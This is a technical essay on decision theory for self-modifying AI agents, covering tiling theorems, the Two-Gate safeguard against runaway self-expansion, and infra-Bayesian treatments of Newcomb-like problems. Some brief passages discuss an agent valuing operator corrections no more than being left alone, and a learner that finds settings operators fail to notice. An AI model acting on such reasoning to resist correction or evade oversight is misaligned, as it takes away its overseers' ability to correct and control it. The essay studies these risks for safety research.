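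One can build such an agent by holding an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with some money and bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. This resembles the market in logical induction, except that payouts depend on the agent's rewards rather than on published theorems.

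A self-modifying agent could treat "let my later self choose" and "wire in the fast setting" as the recommendations of two hypotheses. It would then learn from results whether its later choices are worth 0.8 or 0.95, instead of assuming their value. But this takes many similar decisions, and the guarantee holds only in the long run. The theory also scores each decision by that day's reward, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a test that earns a high reward today and wrecks the plant next month.

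### The case for working on tiling now

Demski bases his case for this research on the view that a proposed safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes the research he supervises at the AI safety training programme, says that the field still lacks fundamental knowledge about how one agent can trust another. Observation is less reliable here than elsewhere because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that would otherwise hold. The parent that judged its successor by a thousand well-executed jobs faced the same difficulty.

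The 2025 paper lists four uses for tiling theorems. They could show that an AI system will keep safeguards it is able to remove. They could show when people are justified in trusting an AI system's decisions, and when a system will be content to let people modify it or shut it down. They could also be used to test decision theories, since a theory that recommends replacing itself with another is in a sense inconsistent.

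The main objection to this research is the time it would take. Demski concedes that the results are very theoretical and have a long way to go before they give advice that isn't already obvious. Progress requires new ideas as well as mathematical skill, so it is hard to add researchers quickly.

Demski disagreed with the reader who had proposed keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed. He said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, since results about probabilities seem strong enough. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and that they tile under reasonable assumptions, than have an agent prove each action safe. He was more pessimistic than the reader about fixing the top level of an algorithm that nobody understands, because it might contain inner agents with their own aims for self-improvement. He thought knowing what the algorithm converges to would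 not help, because interesting systems take too long to converge. The reader replied that a good guarantee about the whole system would already imply that its parts could not pursue such aims. They disagreed about whether anyone could obtain that guarantee without understanding the algorithm.

### Which changes leave an agent able to learn

A fixed top level reappears in a theorem about a different danger, that an agent improves its performance now in a way that damages its later learning. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a system that learns to predict from examples and can also rewrite itself. They divide the learner into five parts and consider changes to one part at a time. They later retitled the paper *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* and changed its central condition.

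| Part the agent rewrites | Example | What happens to learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | Adding new features or kinds of rule | Depends on how rich the reachable rules become |
| Architecture | Making a neural network wider | Same test, applied to the rules that the network can express |
| Scheduler that proposes and approves changes | Rejecting some edits | Same test, applied to the rules it lets through |
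| Training algorithm | Changing step sizes | Cannot rescue a class that is too rich |
| Computer | Moving to a machine with a small fixed memory | Can be lost; a move between ordinary computers is harmless |

Learnability here has its usual statistical meaning. The examples are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. A class of rules is learnable if some number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution, for the learner to perform nearly as well as the best rule in the class with high probability.

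The measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the pressure is at least *k*" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule says yes to a low reading and no to a higher one. In the revised paper, the agent's learning problem stays learnable exactly when

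$$\mathrm{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H \,\in\, \mathcal{H}_{\mathrm{reach}}(u)} H\Big) < \infty$$

Here 𝓗_reach(u) contains every class that the agent could come to use by accepting changes that raise its utility *u*.

A standard argument shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the reachable rules can label 10,000 cases in every possible way, and the agent sees 1,000 examples. At least 9,000 cases remain unseen. If coin tosses set the labels, the agent gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, so its expected error is at least 45%. For any learner, then, some labelling produces an expected error at least that high, although one of the reachable rules makes no mistakes. If the VC dimension is infinite, the same argument applies to any fixed number of examples. If it is a finite K, the error measured on *n* examples is close to the true error for all the reachable rules at once, within a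 margin that shrinks like √(K/n).

The first version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each reachable class separately, which is not enough. Suppose each of an agent's classes contains a single rule, a complete table of answers, and so has VC dimension 0. If the agent can swap its table for any other that fits its data better, it can end with a table that is perfect on its examples and arbitrary everywhere else. The problem shows up in the union of the classes, which contains every table.

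The last row of the table is less obvious, because a small memory limits what the agent can learn without changing the class of rules it is meant to learn. A machine with three memory states can end its training with only one of three rules. Together, those rules can give a pressure reading only eight different patterns of answers, so among any nine readings, two get the same answer from each rule. If the true cut-off lies between those two readings and they are the only ones that occur, equally often, the machine is wrong half the time. An ordinary computer avoids this problem because it has enough memory to store the cut-off.

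### How an agent loses the ability, and a safeguard

Wang and colleagues assume an agent that makes a change only if it can prove that its utility will rise immediately. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the proof is a finite calculation on data the agent already has and doesn't involve what any successor will prove. Suppose the utility rewards both fit to the data and capacity itself, and some available change always raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the fit. The agent then keeps accepting such changes, and the set of hypotheses it can reach has infinite VC dimension.

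The reward for capacity is the weak point because it makes the outcome almost automatic. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without this reward can also cross the boundary if nothing stops it from accepting richer classes, but whether it does depends on the changes it encounters. Crossing the boundary need not stop the agent from learning. Statisticians have long known that a learner can succeed by starting with simple classes and moving to richer ones as its data grow, even when the union of all the classes has infinite VC dimension. The number of examples it needs then depends on how complicated the true rule is, so nobody can state one number in advance.

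The safeguard they propose, called Two-Gate, checks each change against two conditions. The new class must lie within a family of rules, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most a cap K(m) that depends on the number *m* of training examples. The error R̂ on a separate validation set must also fall by a clear margin:

$$\hat R_V(h_{\mathrm{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\mathrm{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

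Here ε_V bounds how far the validation error can be from the true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the minimum improvement in true error that the designer requires. Suppose ε_V is 0.02 and τ is 0.01. A change that cuts the validation error from 0.30 to 0.25 passes. The old rule's true error is at least 0.28 and the new rule's is at most 0.27, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.01. Because the bound covers the whole family at once, the agent can use the same validation set for every change, as long as nobody adjusts the family or the margins after seeing it. But each accepted change lowers the validation error by at least 0.05, so an agent that starts at 0.30 can accept at most six changes. To keep improving, it needs more data, which reduces ε_V and may justify a higher cap.

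The revised paper gives weaker guarantees than the first version. Originally, the agent's final rule was supposed to be nearly as good as the best in the whole capped family. The revision compares it only with the best rule in the class where the agent stops, and that rule may be poor. A bound on the effects of changing the training algorithm has weakened more. It limits the expected gap between true error and training error, and it depends on M, the sum of all the step sizes in training. The bound was proportional to M in the first version, but in the revision it grows like M·e^(βM), where β measures how sharply the loss curves. With β = 1, raising M from 1 to 10 multiplies the revised bound by about 81,000. The revision also requires the step schedule to stay the same when one training example is replaced, which excludes an agent that tunes its training by looking at its training data.

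The revised paper states that Two-Gate works only if the agent can't change the rule that approves changes, or if every change it can make to that rule keeps the same cap on richness. The first option is the fixed top level that Demski's reader suggested. The second requires the rule to approve its own replacement, which is a small tiling problem, although checking a cap on richness is much easier than checking a successor's judgement.

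The first version also reported experiments that compared Two-Gate with policies designed to keep expanding the learner. In one, Two-Gate accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350, while the expanding policy reached 0.409. In another, the class of rules stayed fixed and Two-Gate stopped training once the step sizes added up to a preset total, which kept the gap between test and training loss small. These results show that the safeguard can prevent a failure that the experiments were designed to produce. The revised paper leaves the experiments out.

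They had partly answered the objection that large neural networks often predict well even though they can fit almost anything. Wang and colleagues replied that one such network may be fine, but that an agent which enlarges itself hundreds of times accumulates risk. That may be true, but their theorem doesn't show it, because the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data. An agent without such a guarantee may still do well on the data it meets.

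### Keeping goals and keeping the ability to learn

An agent can satisfy the conditions of the tiling theorem and never learn anything. Suppose it is certain from the start that a tank is always half full, and that a sensor reading of "full" means the sensor is broken. It can know its own decision rule, value its later choices correctly according to its beliefs, and find no reason to rewrite itself, so it will keep its goals but also its false belief about the tank.

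Conversely, a condition that preserves the ability to learn need not preserve goals. Wang and colleagues keep the utility function fixed, outside the five parts that their agent may rewrite. If something did replace the agent's goal, the agent could still satisfy the cap on richness. For example, a controller that learns which settings are safe and one that learns which settings the operators fail to notice could use the same family of rules.

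The conflict between utility and learning in the paper's first title also depends on the agent being short-sighted and counting only an immediate rise in utility. An agent that maximised expected utility over its whole life, like the one in the tiling theorem, would also count the utility it expected to lose by learning less. How accurately it estimated that loss would depend on its prior, and the agent that is certain about the tank expects no loss.

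*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats the ability to learn as the basis of safety. It argues that human feedback, written principles and tests meant to provoke bad behaviour are all signals for the system to learn from, and that a finite amount of correction no longer generalises if the system reshapes itself without limit. The paper also has a different list of five parts, which drops the architecture and the computer and adds the agent's memory and reward channel. The reward channel matters most for goals, because an agent that can rewrite it can change what it learns to want.

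An agent that can learn from corrections won't necessarily accept them. If an operator's change to a tiling agent has the same effect as a modification the agent could have made itself, the theorem's inequality also applies to that change, so the agent estimates that it is worth at most as much as being left alone. Demski and colleagues list an AI system's willingness to let people modify it among the problems that tiling should eventually address, but their theorem doesn't yet establish it.

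## Newcomb's problem as something to be learned

Newcomb's problem takes place in a fair world, as the tiling theorem requires, but a predictor forecasts the agent's policy and acts on the forecast before the agent moves.

A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The player can take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise. The player knows all this, and knows that the predictor is nearly always right.

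| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb came up with the problem in 1960 but never published it. He discussed it with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote an influential essay about it in 1969, and with the *Scientific American* columnist Martin Gardner. Gardner's second column on the problem brought in more mail than any other he wrote, according to Benford (2010).

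### Answers that start from a known game

Causal decision theory values an action by its effects. Box B is already either full or empty, and the player's choice can't change that. If the box is full with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so the causal theorist takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory values an action by the expected reward given that the agent takes it. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000α dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − α) + 1,000. For α = 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000. The evidential theorist one-boxes whenever α is above 0.5005.

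MIRI's researchers also studied agents that search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do *a*, I get *u* dollars" and take the action with the highest amount they can prove. If the predictor works by running the agent's own program, the program must give the predictor the same answer that it gives in the game. The agent can then easily prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so it one-boxes. But an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so if the agent could prove that it won't one-box, it could also prove that one-boxing pays nothing. Arguments like Löb's can produce misleading proofs of this kind, so the agent needs a further rule to block them, such as immediately taking any action it proves it won't take.

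### Letting the data decide

All these theories assume the agent already has a description of the game. Kosoy objected in 2018 that a real agent has to learn the description. Suppose an agent plays many rounds against a perfect predictor. Whenever it takes one box it finds a million dollars, and whenever it takes both it gets a thousand. It sees inside box B only after choosing, so its data are the same as if a machine had filled the box after the choice, and the hypothesis "taking one box makes the money appear" fits every round. Kosoy concluded that AIXI would learn to one-box, even though it resembles a causal decision theorist, because the causal relations it learns need not be the physical ones.

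Her working hypothesis was that three developments would mostly solve or dissolve decision theory. The first was a theory of learning in environments that the agent can't simulate, which is needed because most problems of this type contain a predictor more complex than the agent. The second was a way for machines to learn human values, which would also teach them something about how people decide. The third was an account of self-modification.

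The claim about ordinary learners has some experimental support. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied reinforcement learning to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They reported that unmodified standard algorithms end up with the solution that maximises expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem usually means one-boxing.

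One can object that repetition changes the puzzle. If the predictor forecasts from past behaviour, one-boxing today causes full boxes tomorrow, and a causal decision theorist would one-box too. In the philosophers' version, the player gets a single turn and has no data. Kosoy answers that literal repetition isn't essential, because the agent only needs to gather enough information, perhaps from quite different situations, to work out what kind of game it is in. She doesn't say how an agent would do this for a game it meets once.

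What an agent learns also depends on who assigns its rewards. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases it on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. If the overseer reasons causally and scores each choice before anyone opens box B, two-boxing always scores $1,000 higher. A learner trained on these scores would therefore come to two-box, even if it repeatedly missed out on the $1 million.

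### When the predictor reads the policy

Even with honest payoffs, an ordinary learner can end up two-boxing. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, open with the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car experiments by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The results may well favour careful driving. But once people know that these cars are always careful, they cut them off and refuse to give way, so journeys take much longer and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit. The outcome depends on the car's known policy as well as what it does that day.

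In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the agent is to one-box but not what it will do in a given round. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills box B with probability *p*. The million is worth 10 points and the thousand is worth 5, so the expected payoffs are

$$q_\pi(\text{one box}) = 10p, \qquad q_\pi(\text{both boxes}) = 10p + 5$$

and the agent's average payoff is 5 + 5*p*. The best policy is therefore always to one-box, which earns 10.

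Suppose a learner estimates the value of each action from experience and mostly takes the one with the higher estimate. At first it one-boxes in 95% of rounds and tries two-boxing in the rest. Box B is full 95% of the time whichever action it takes, so one-boxing pays 9.5 on average and two-boxing pays 14.5, and the learner shifts towards two-boxing. Once it two-boxes in 95% of rounds, one-boxing pays 0.5 and two-boxing pays 5.5. Its average payoff has fallen from 9.75 to 5.25, even though two-boxing paid 5 more than one-boxing at every stage.

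Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if the agent would still endorse the chosen action, given that it has made that decision. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action that it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy:

$$\pi(a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(a')$$

They prove that a value-based learner can only settle on a strongly ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it eventually takes the action it estimates to be best almost always. In their Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always two-box. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, but only because it stops learning what two-boxing would pay.

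This is consistent with Kosoy's example. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The game is then an ordinary environment where one-boxing pays more, and a standard learner finds this out. They think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because these can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone who knows the source code can work out the probabilities of their actions. Kosoy has since said that classical reinforcement learning succeeds in the original problem but in general fails to reach the best reward in repeated Newcomb-like games.

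Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and waits there. The agent scores 10 if it picks the other city and 0 if it meets Death. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which scores 5 on average and is the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner that picks the action it currently rates highest, except for occasional random trials, always favours one city, so it can't follow this policy and never converges. A learner that makes actions more likely the better they look can choose each city equally often. But Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions in which this kind of learner also fails to converge, because its updates near the even mixture push it further away.

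A learner can also settle on a suboptimal ratifiable policy. Suppose an opponent draws its move from the agent's own policy, and each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, since switching to *a* against an opponent who plays *b* earns nothing. A learner can therefore keep choosing *b* and earn half of what it would by always choosing *a*.

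These results concern learners that compare actions while their policy stays roughly the same. A learner that followed each policy for a long time and compared the totals would see that always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. Kosoy regards this as blind trial and error, like Exp3. Bell and colleagues still expect practical methods to build on value-based learning, since most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like. Value-based learners sometimes find the best policy anyway, as some do in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities.

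### Leaving the prediction to Murphy

An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies and also has a hypothesis about the predictor. The agent can't simulate the predictor, which may be simulating the agent, so its model is incomplete and leaves the prediction open. Murphy chooses between the two environments in the model. In one, the predictor expected one-boxing and filled box B. In the other, it expected two-boxing and left the box empty.

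This is not enough for the agent to get the million. Nothing in the model connects the prediction with what the agent does, so Murphy can leave the opaque box empty whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. One-boxing then gets the agent nothing and two-boxing gets it $1,000, so it two-boxes.

Kosoy and Appel made the connection with what they called the Nirvana trick. Any history in which the prediction is wrong receives the greatest possible reward, which is infinite in the simplest version. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so Murphy never chooses a wrong prediction.

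| Policy | Murphy picks "expected one-boxing" | Murphy picks "expected two-boxing" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | ∞ (prediction wrong) | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | ∞ (prediction wrong) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing now guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. If the game repeats and the agent's class of models includes this one, an agent that keeps two-boxing has a regret of $999,000 per round. An agent with vanishing regret must therefore one-box in almost every round.

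The method also works for a predictor that makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy correctly but fills the box incorrectly 10% of the time. Murphy still chooses the policy that the predictor reads, and a misreading still leads to infinite reward, but whether the box matches the reading is now random. The expected reward is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

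Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested the planning half of this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which presents what they describe as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems without states. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box pays 10, the transparent box pays 1, and the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's probability of one-boxing. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is the best policy in both cases. It also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, it had nothing to learn. It calculated the value of each policy from those numbers, and an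 evidential agent would also have one-boxed.

### Is the answer built in?

A reader of an introduction to the theory thought the trick amounted to evidential decision theory, since an evidential agent that gives no credence to worlds where the predictor errs would also value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. The author agreed that the two coincide in Newcomb's problem but said they differ elsewhere, because an evidential agent reasons only about what is still possible after its observations.

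*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through one such case, called XOR blackmail. There is a 1% chance that an agent's house has termites that will do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter in two cases, when the house has no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, and when the house has termites and the agent won't pay. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But an agent with the policy of paying gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so it loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent that refuses loses $10,000 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies from the start and refuses.

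Another critic argued that the theory seems to contribute nothing to the solution. The trick adds impossible cases with infinite reward, which the worst-case rule then ignores, so its users could just as well have crossed those cases out by hand.

One reply derives the trick from a more general operation. A third-person hypothesis describes the world from outside, including the policy of the agent in it. A first-person hypothesis describes what the agent could observe under each policy it might choose. To translate a third-person hypothesis into first-person terms, one takes each policy in turn and keeps only the worlds whose agent follows it. In a worst-case calculation, removing a world is equivalent to giving it infinite reward, since Murphy won't choose it either way. On this account one could indeed cross the cases out, but the translation gives a reason to do so that applies to every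 problem, not just Newcomb's.

Kosoy replied that the critic had missed the main point. She considers causal and evidential decision theory too simple to compare against, because both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory requires. In her view, the right comparison is with classical reinforcement learning, which fails in many repeated games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in these games, under a condition that the ordinary Newcomb's problem meets. She added that this describes a standard for algorithms to meet, not a particular algorithm.

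Her reply is stronger if the predictor is only one of the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent also has a model in which Murphy may fill or empty box B whatever the agent does. Under the predictor model, an agent that one-boxes never finds the box empty, so a single empty box refutes that model. The agent then falls back on the other model, where two-boxing guarantees $1,000 and one-boxing guarantees nothing. The designers therefore supply the hypothesis of a perfect predictor, and the agent learns from experience whether to keep acting on it. However, an ordinary learner can also do this in the plain Newcomb's problem, where the infra-Bayesian model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing produces a full box.

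Another commenter suggested giving wrong predictions a reward of minus infinity and letting the agent assume the best case instead of the worst. One-boxing would then be worth the larger of $1,000,000 and −∞, and two-boxing the larger of −∞ and $1,000, so the agent would still one-box. Kosoy prefers the worst-case rule because best-case reasoning provides no comparable guarantees.

### Removing the infinite reward

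Kosoy told the critic that a more general version of the theory makes the trick unnecessary. Instead of sending the agent to a state of infinite reward, a wrong prediction makes the continuation of the history vanish. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* spells this out with "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1:

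$$\theta(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_x \theta(x) \le 1$$

The probabilities in a contribution can sum to less than 1, and the missing probability is the probability of a logical contradiction. For example, a contribution might give probability 0.7 to a full box and 0.2 to an empty one, leaving 0.1 for cases that can't consistently happen.

In this model, the hidden state records the policy that the predictor expects. At the start of each round, Murphy may set it to any policy. If the agent's action agrees with that policy, the game continues by its normal rules; otherwise, every later state gets probability zero.

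The construction uses losses instead of rewards, so Murphy tries to maximize the expected loss. Finding $1,000,000 counts as a loss of 0 and finding $1,000 as a loss of 1. The $1,001,000 outcome needs no loss because it never occurs. If the agent one-boxes, a correct prediction gives a loss of 0, and a wrong one also gives 0 because no outcome is left to assign a loss to. If it two-boxes, a correct prediction gives a loss of 1 and a wrong one gives 0. The worst case is therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing.

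In Newcomb's problem this is the same calculation as before, since a vanished history counts as a loss of zero, the best possible result. The method differs from assigning an infinite reward when only part of a history vanishes. Suppose Murphy sets the blackmailer to expect payment, but the agent would refuse. In the 99% of cases without termites, the agent receives the letter and refuses, so those cases vanish. The 1% with termites remains, because no letter arrives and the agent has no prediction to contradict, and it contributes an expected loss of $10,000. With an infinite reward, the 99% would make the expected result infinitely good, and the loss from termites would no longer count.

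The construction replaces an arbitrary reward with a rule about which histories are consistent. Unlike the reward, the rule doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The model still rules out wrong predictions, so the assumption behind the trick remains.

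## Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent learns something before choosing that seems to count against the policy with the highest average payoff.

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this and sees tails. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing, so causal and evidential decision theory both refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of refusing is worth nothing and a policy of paying is worth

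$$\tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 100 = 4{,}950 \text{ dollars.}$$

In transparent Newcomb, the player can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicted that the player, on seeing the box full, would take box B alone. A player who sees box B full can also take the $1,000 in the other box, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend doing so. But players who would do this never see box B full, and they leave with $1,000.

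### Deciding before looking

An updateless agent pays the mugger and leaves the extra $1,000 behind. It follows the policy that was best given its beliefs before the toss. It believes as firmly as anyone else that the coin landed tails, but it doesn't use that belief to re-evaluate its policy.

The case for this way of choosing rests on the value of commitment. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert. A driver who reads people well offers a lift in return for a reward on arrival. Someone who makes the best choice at each step would keep the money once in the city, so the driver leaves that person in the desert. A hitchhiker who could commit to paying would do so, just as an agent that could rewrite itself before the mugger's coin toss would make itself pay.

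One can object that the agent in the puzzle never made such a commitment. Committing may have been wise, but that doesn't show that someone who has already seen tails should pay. Still, many people find the commitment argument natural. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned evidentially. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasons also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

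A purely updateless agent has to choose its whole policy in advance. Updating on observations as they arrive would be more practical, provided it led to the same choices.

### An update that remembers the other branches

Ordinary updating can make an agent that plans for the worst case abandon its plan, even when no predictor is involved. Suppose an urn holds only red balls or only black balls, and the agent has no probability for either. It then sees a fair coin toss. On heads, it gets $1 if the balls are red. On tails, it chooses between 50 cents for certain and a ticket that pays $1 if the balls are black. The table gives the average value of each plan before the toss.

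| Plan for tails | Red urn | Black urn | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 50 cents | $0.75 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Take the ticket | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The agent should plan to take the ticket. If the coin then lands tails and the agent conditions each hypothesis on tails separately, the ticket is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 50 cents. Economists call this method full Bayesian updating, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives it from axioms about rational choice.

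The method discards the fact that the red urn would have paid on heads, which is why the ticket was a good hedge. Kosoy and Appel's rule keeps this information in the pairs (m, b) that make up an infradistribution. When the agent observes a history *h*, each pair changes as follows:

$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\frac{1}{P}\left(m|_h,\;\; b+\int_{\text{not }h} U\,dm - c\right)$$

Here m|ₕ is the part of m that covers histories beginning with *h*, and the integral is the utility U that the agent's plan would have earned in all the other branches. The numbers c and P are the same for every pair. They restore the set's usual scaling and don't affect which action is best.

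After tails, the red-urn and black-urn hypotheses each have weight 0.5. The red-urn hypothesis also has a stored value of $0.50, because heads had probability 0.5 and would have paid $1. The black-urn hypothesis has no stored value. Before rescaling, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.50 = $0.50 if the urn is red and 0.5 × 1 + 0 = $0.50 if it is black. The certain 50 cents is worth $0.75 if the urn is red and $0.25 if it is black. These values match the table, so the agent takes the ticket as planned.

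The same calculation makes the agent pay the mugger. Murphy can choose an environment where the predictor expects payment or one where it expects refusal. After tails, both have weight 0.5, and the first also has a stored value of $5,000 from heads. If the agent pays, the Nirvana trick rules out the second environment because its prediction is wrong, and the first gives 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950. If the agent refuses, only the second remains, and it gives nothing. The agent therefore pays, although it knows that it won't receive the $10,000.

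Kosoy and Appel's *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that the rule always agrees with the original plan in this sense. Let π and π′ be two policies that differ only in what they do after *h*. Let V be the worst-case value of a policy at the start, and Vₕ its value after the agent has updated on *h*. Then

$$V_h(\pi) > V_h(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; V(\pi) > V(\pi')$$

and the same holds for "less than" and "equal to". Economists call this property dynamic consistency. An agent that has it never has a reason to tie its own hands before an observation, which is a simple form of the self-trust that tiling results aim at. But the theorem keeps the rest of the plan fixed. If an agent has a poor plan for two branches that only pays to change in both at once, the rule won't reveal this.

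The rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy points out that an equivalent one appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), which describes beliefs through the way people rank actions. She considers the combination with learning theory the main new contribution. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff achieve dynamic consistency differently, by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the original probability distributions. In the urn example, such a rule could keep only the distributions that make black at least as likely as red, so that the ticket still looks at least as good as the 50 cents.

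In both approaches, an agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its goals, so two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can end up with different beliefs. The infra-Bayesian rule also requires the agent to know what it would have done and earned in every branch that didn't happen, and the number of such branches doubles with every yes-or-no observation. adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't solve the problem of computing these branches' value, and *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* treats full knowledge of one's own policy as an ideal that real agents won't meet.

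### The full box that never appears

The method that solves counterfactual mugging fails in transparent Newcomb. The best plan is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, which earns $1,000,000 from a perfect predictor. Suppose Murphy makes the predictor expect the agent to take both boxes in either case. The predictor then leaves box B empty, and the agent sees this, takes both boxes as predicted, and gets $1,000. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would have done with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so no contradiction occurs and the model keeps this history as a possible outcome.

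The table shows every plan against every prediction. A dash marks a contradiction, which Murphy avoids.

| Agent's plan | Predicted: one box if full | Predicted: both if full, one if empty | Predicted: both always | Worst case | Pay from a real perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | – | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both always | – | – | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
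| One always | $1,000,000 | $0 | – | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | – | $0 | – | $0 | $0 |

The best guaranteed payoff is $1,000, and two plans achieve it. One of them earns a thousand times as much as the other from a real predictor, but the model assigns both the same value. Repeating the game doesn't help, because an agent can follow either plan and still have vanishing regret on this model.

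Counterfactual mugging avoids the failure because tails comes up half the time whatever the predictor expects, so if Murphy labels a paying agent as a refuser, the agent can still pay and prove the label wrong. In the version of the theory where contradictory histories vanish, however, Murphy only slightly prefers a correct prediction. Suppose receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1, which makes getting nothing a loss of 0.990. A correct prediction gives the paying agent an expected loss of 0.5. A false one removes the tails branch, leaving 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495.

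*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives a rule of thumb for when the method works. It works when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation in order to avoid ever being in it, because a false prediction puts the agent in that situation, where it can contradict the prediction. It fails when the agent gives something up in a good situation so that the situation can arise. A reversed version of transparent Newcomb is an example of the first case. The predictor leaves box B empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing B empty. The best plan is to take only B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent will take both boxes when B is empty, the agent sees an empty box, takes only that box and contradicts the prediction. The method therefore recommends the best plan.

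The formal condition is called pseudocausality. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines it for a problem ν, which assigns a probability distribution over histories, ν^π, to every policy π. Let C_π be the set of histories in which every action is the one that π would take. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

$$\mathrm{supp}(\nu^{\pi}) \subseteq C_{\pi^*} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is optimal}$$

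where supp(ν^π) is the set of histories that π can actually produce. In other words, if a policy never visibly departs from the optimal one, it must do just as well. Transparent Newcomb violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty box and takes both, which is also what the best plan does with an empty box, yet it earns $999,000 less.

This is stricter than the fairness that the tiling theorem requires, which transparent Newcomb satisfies.

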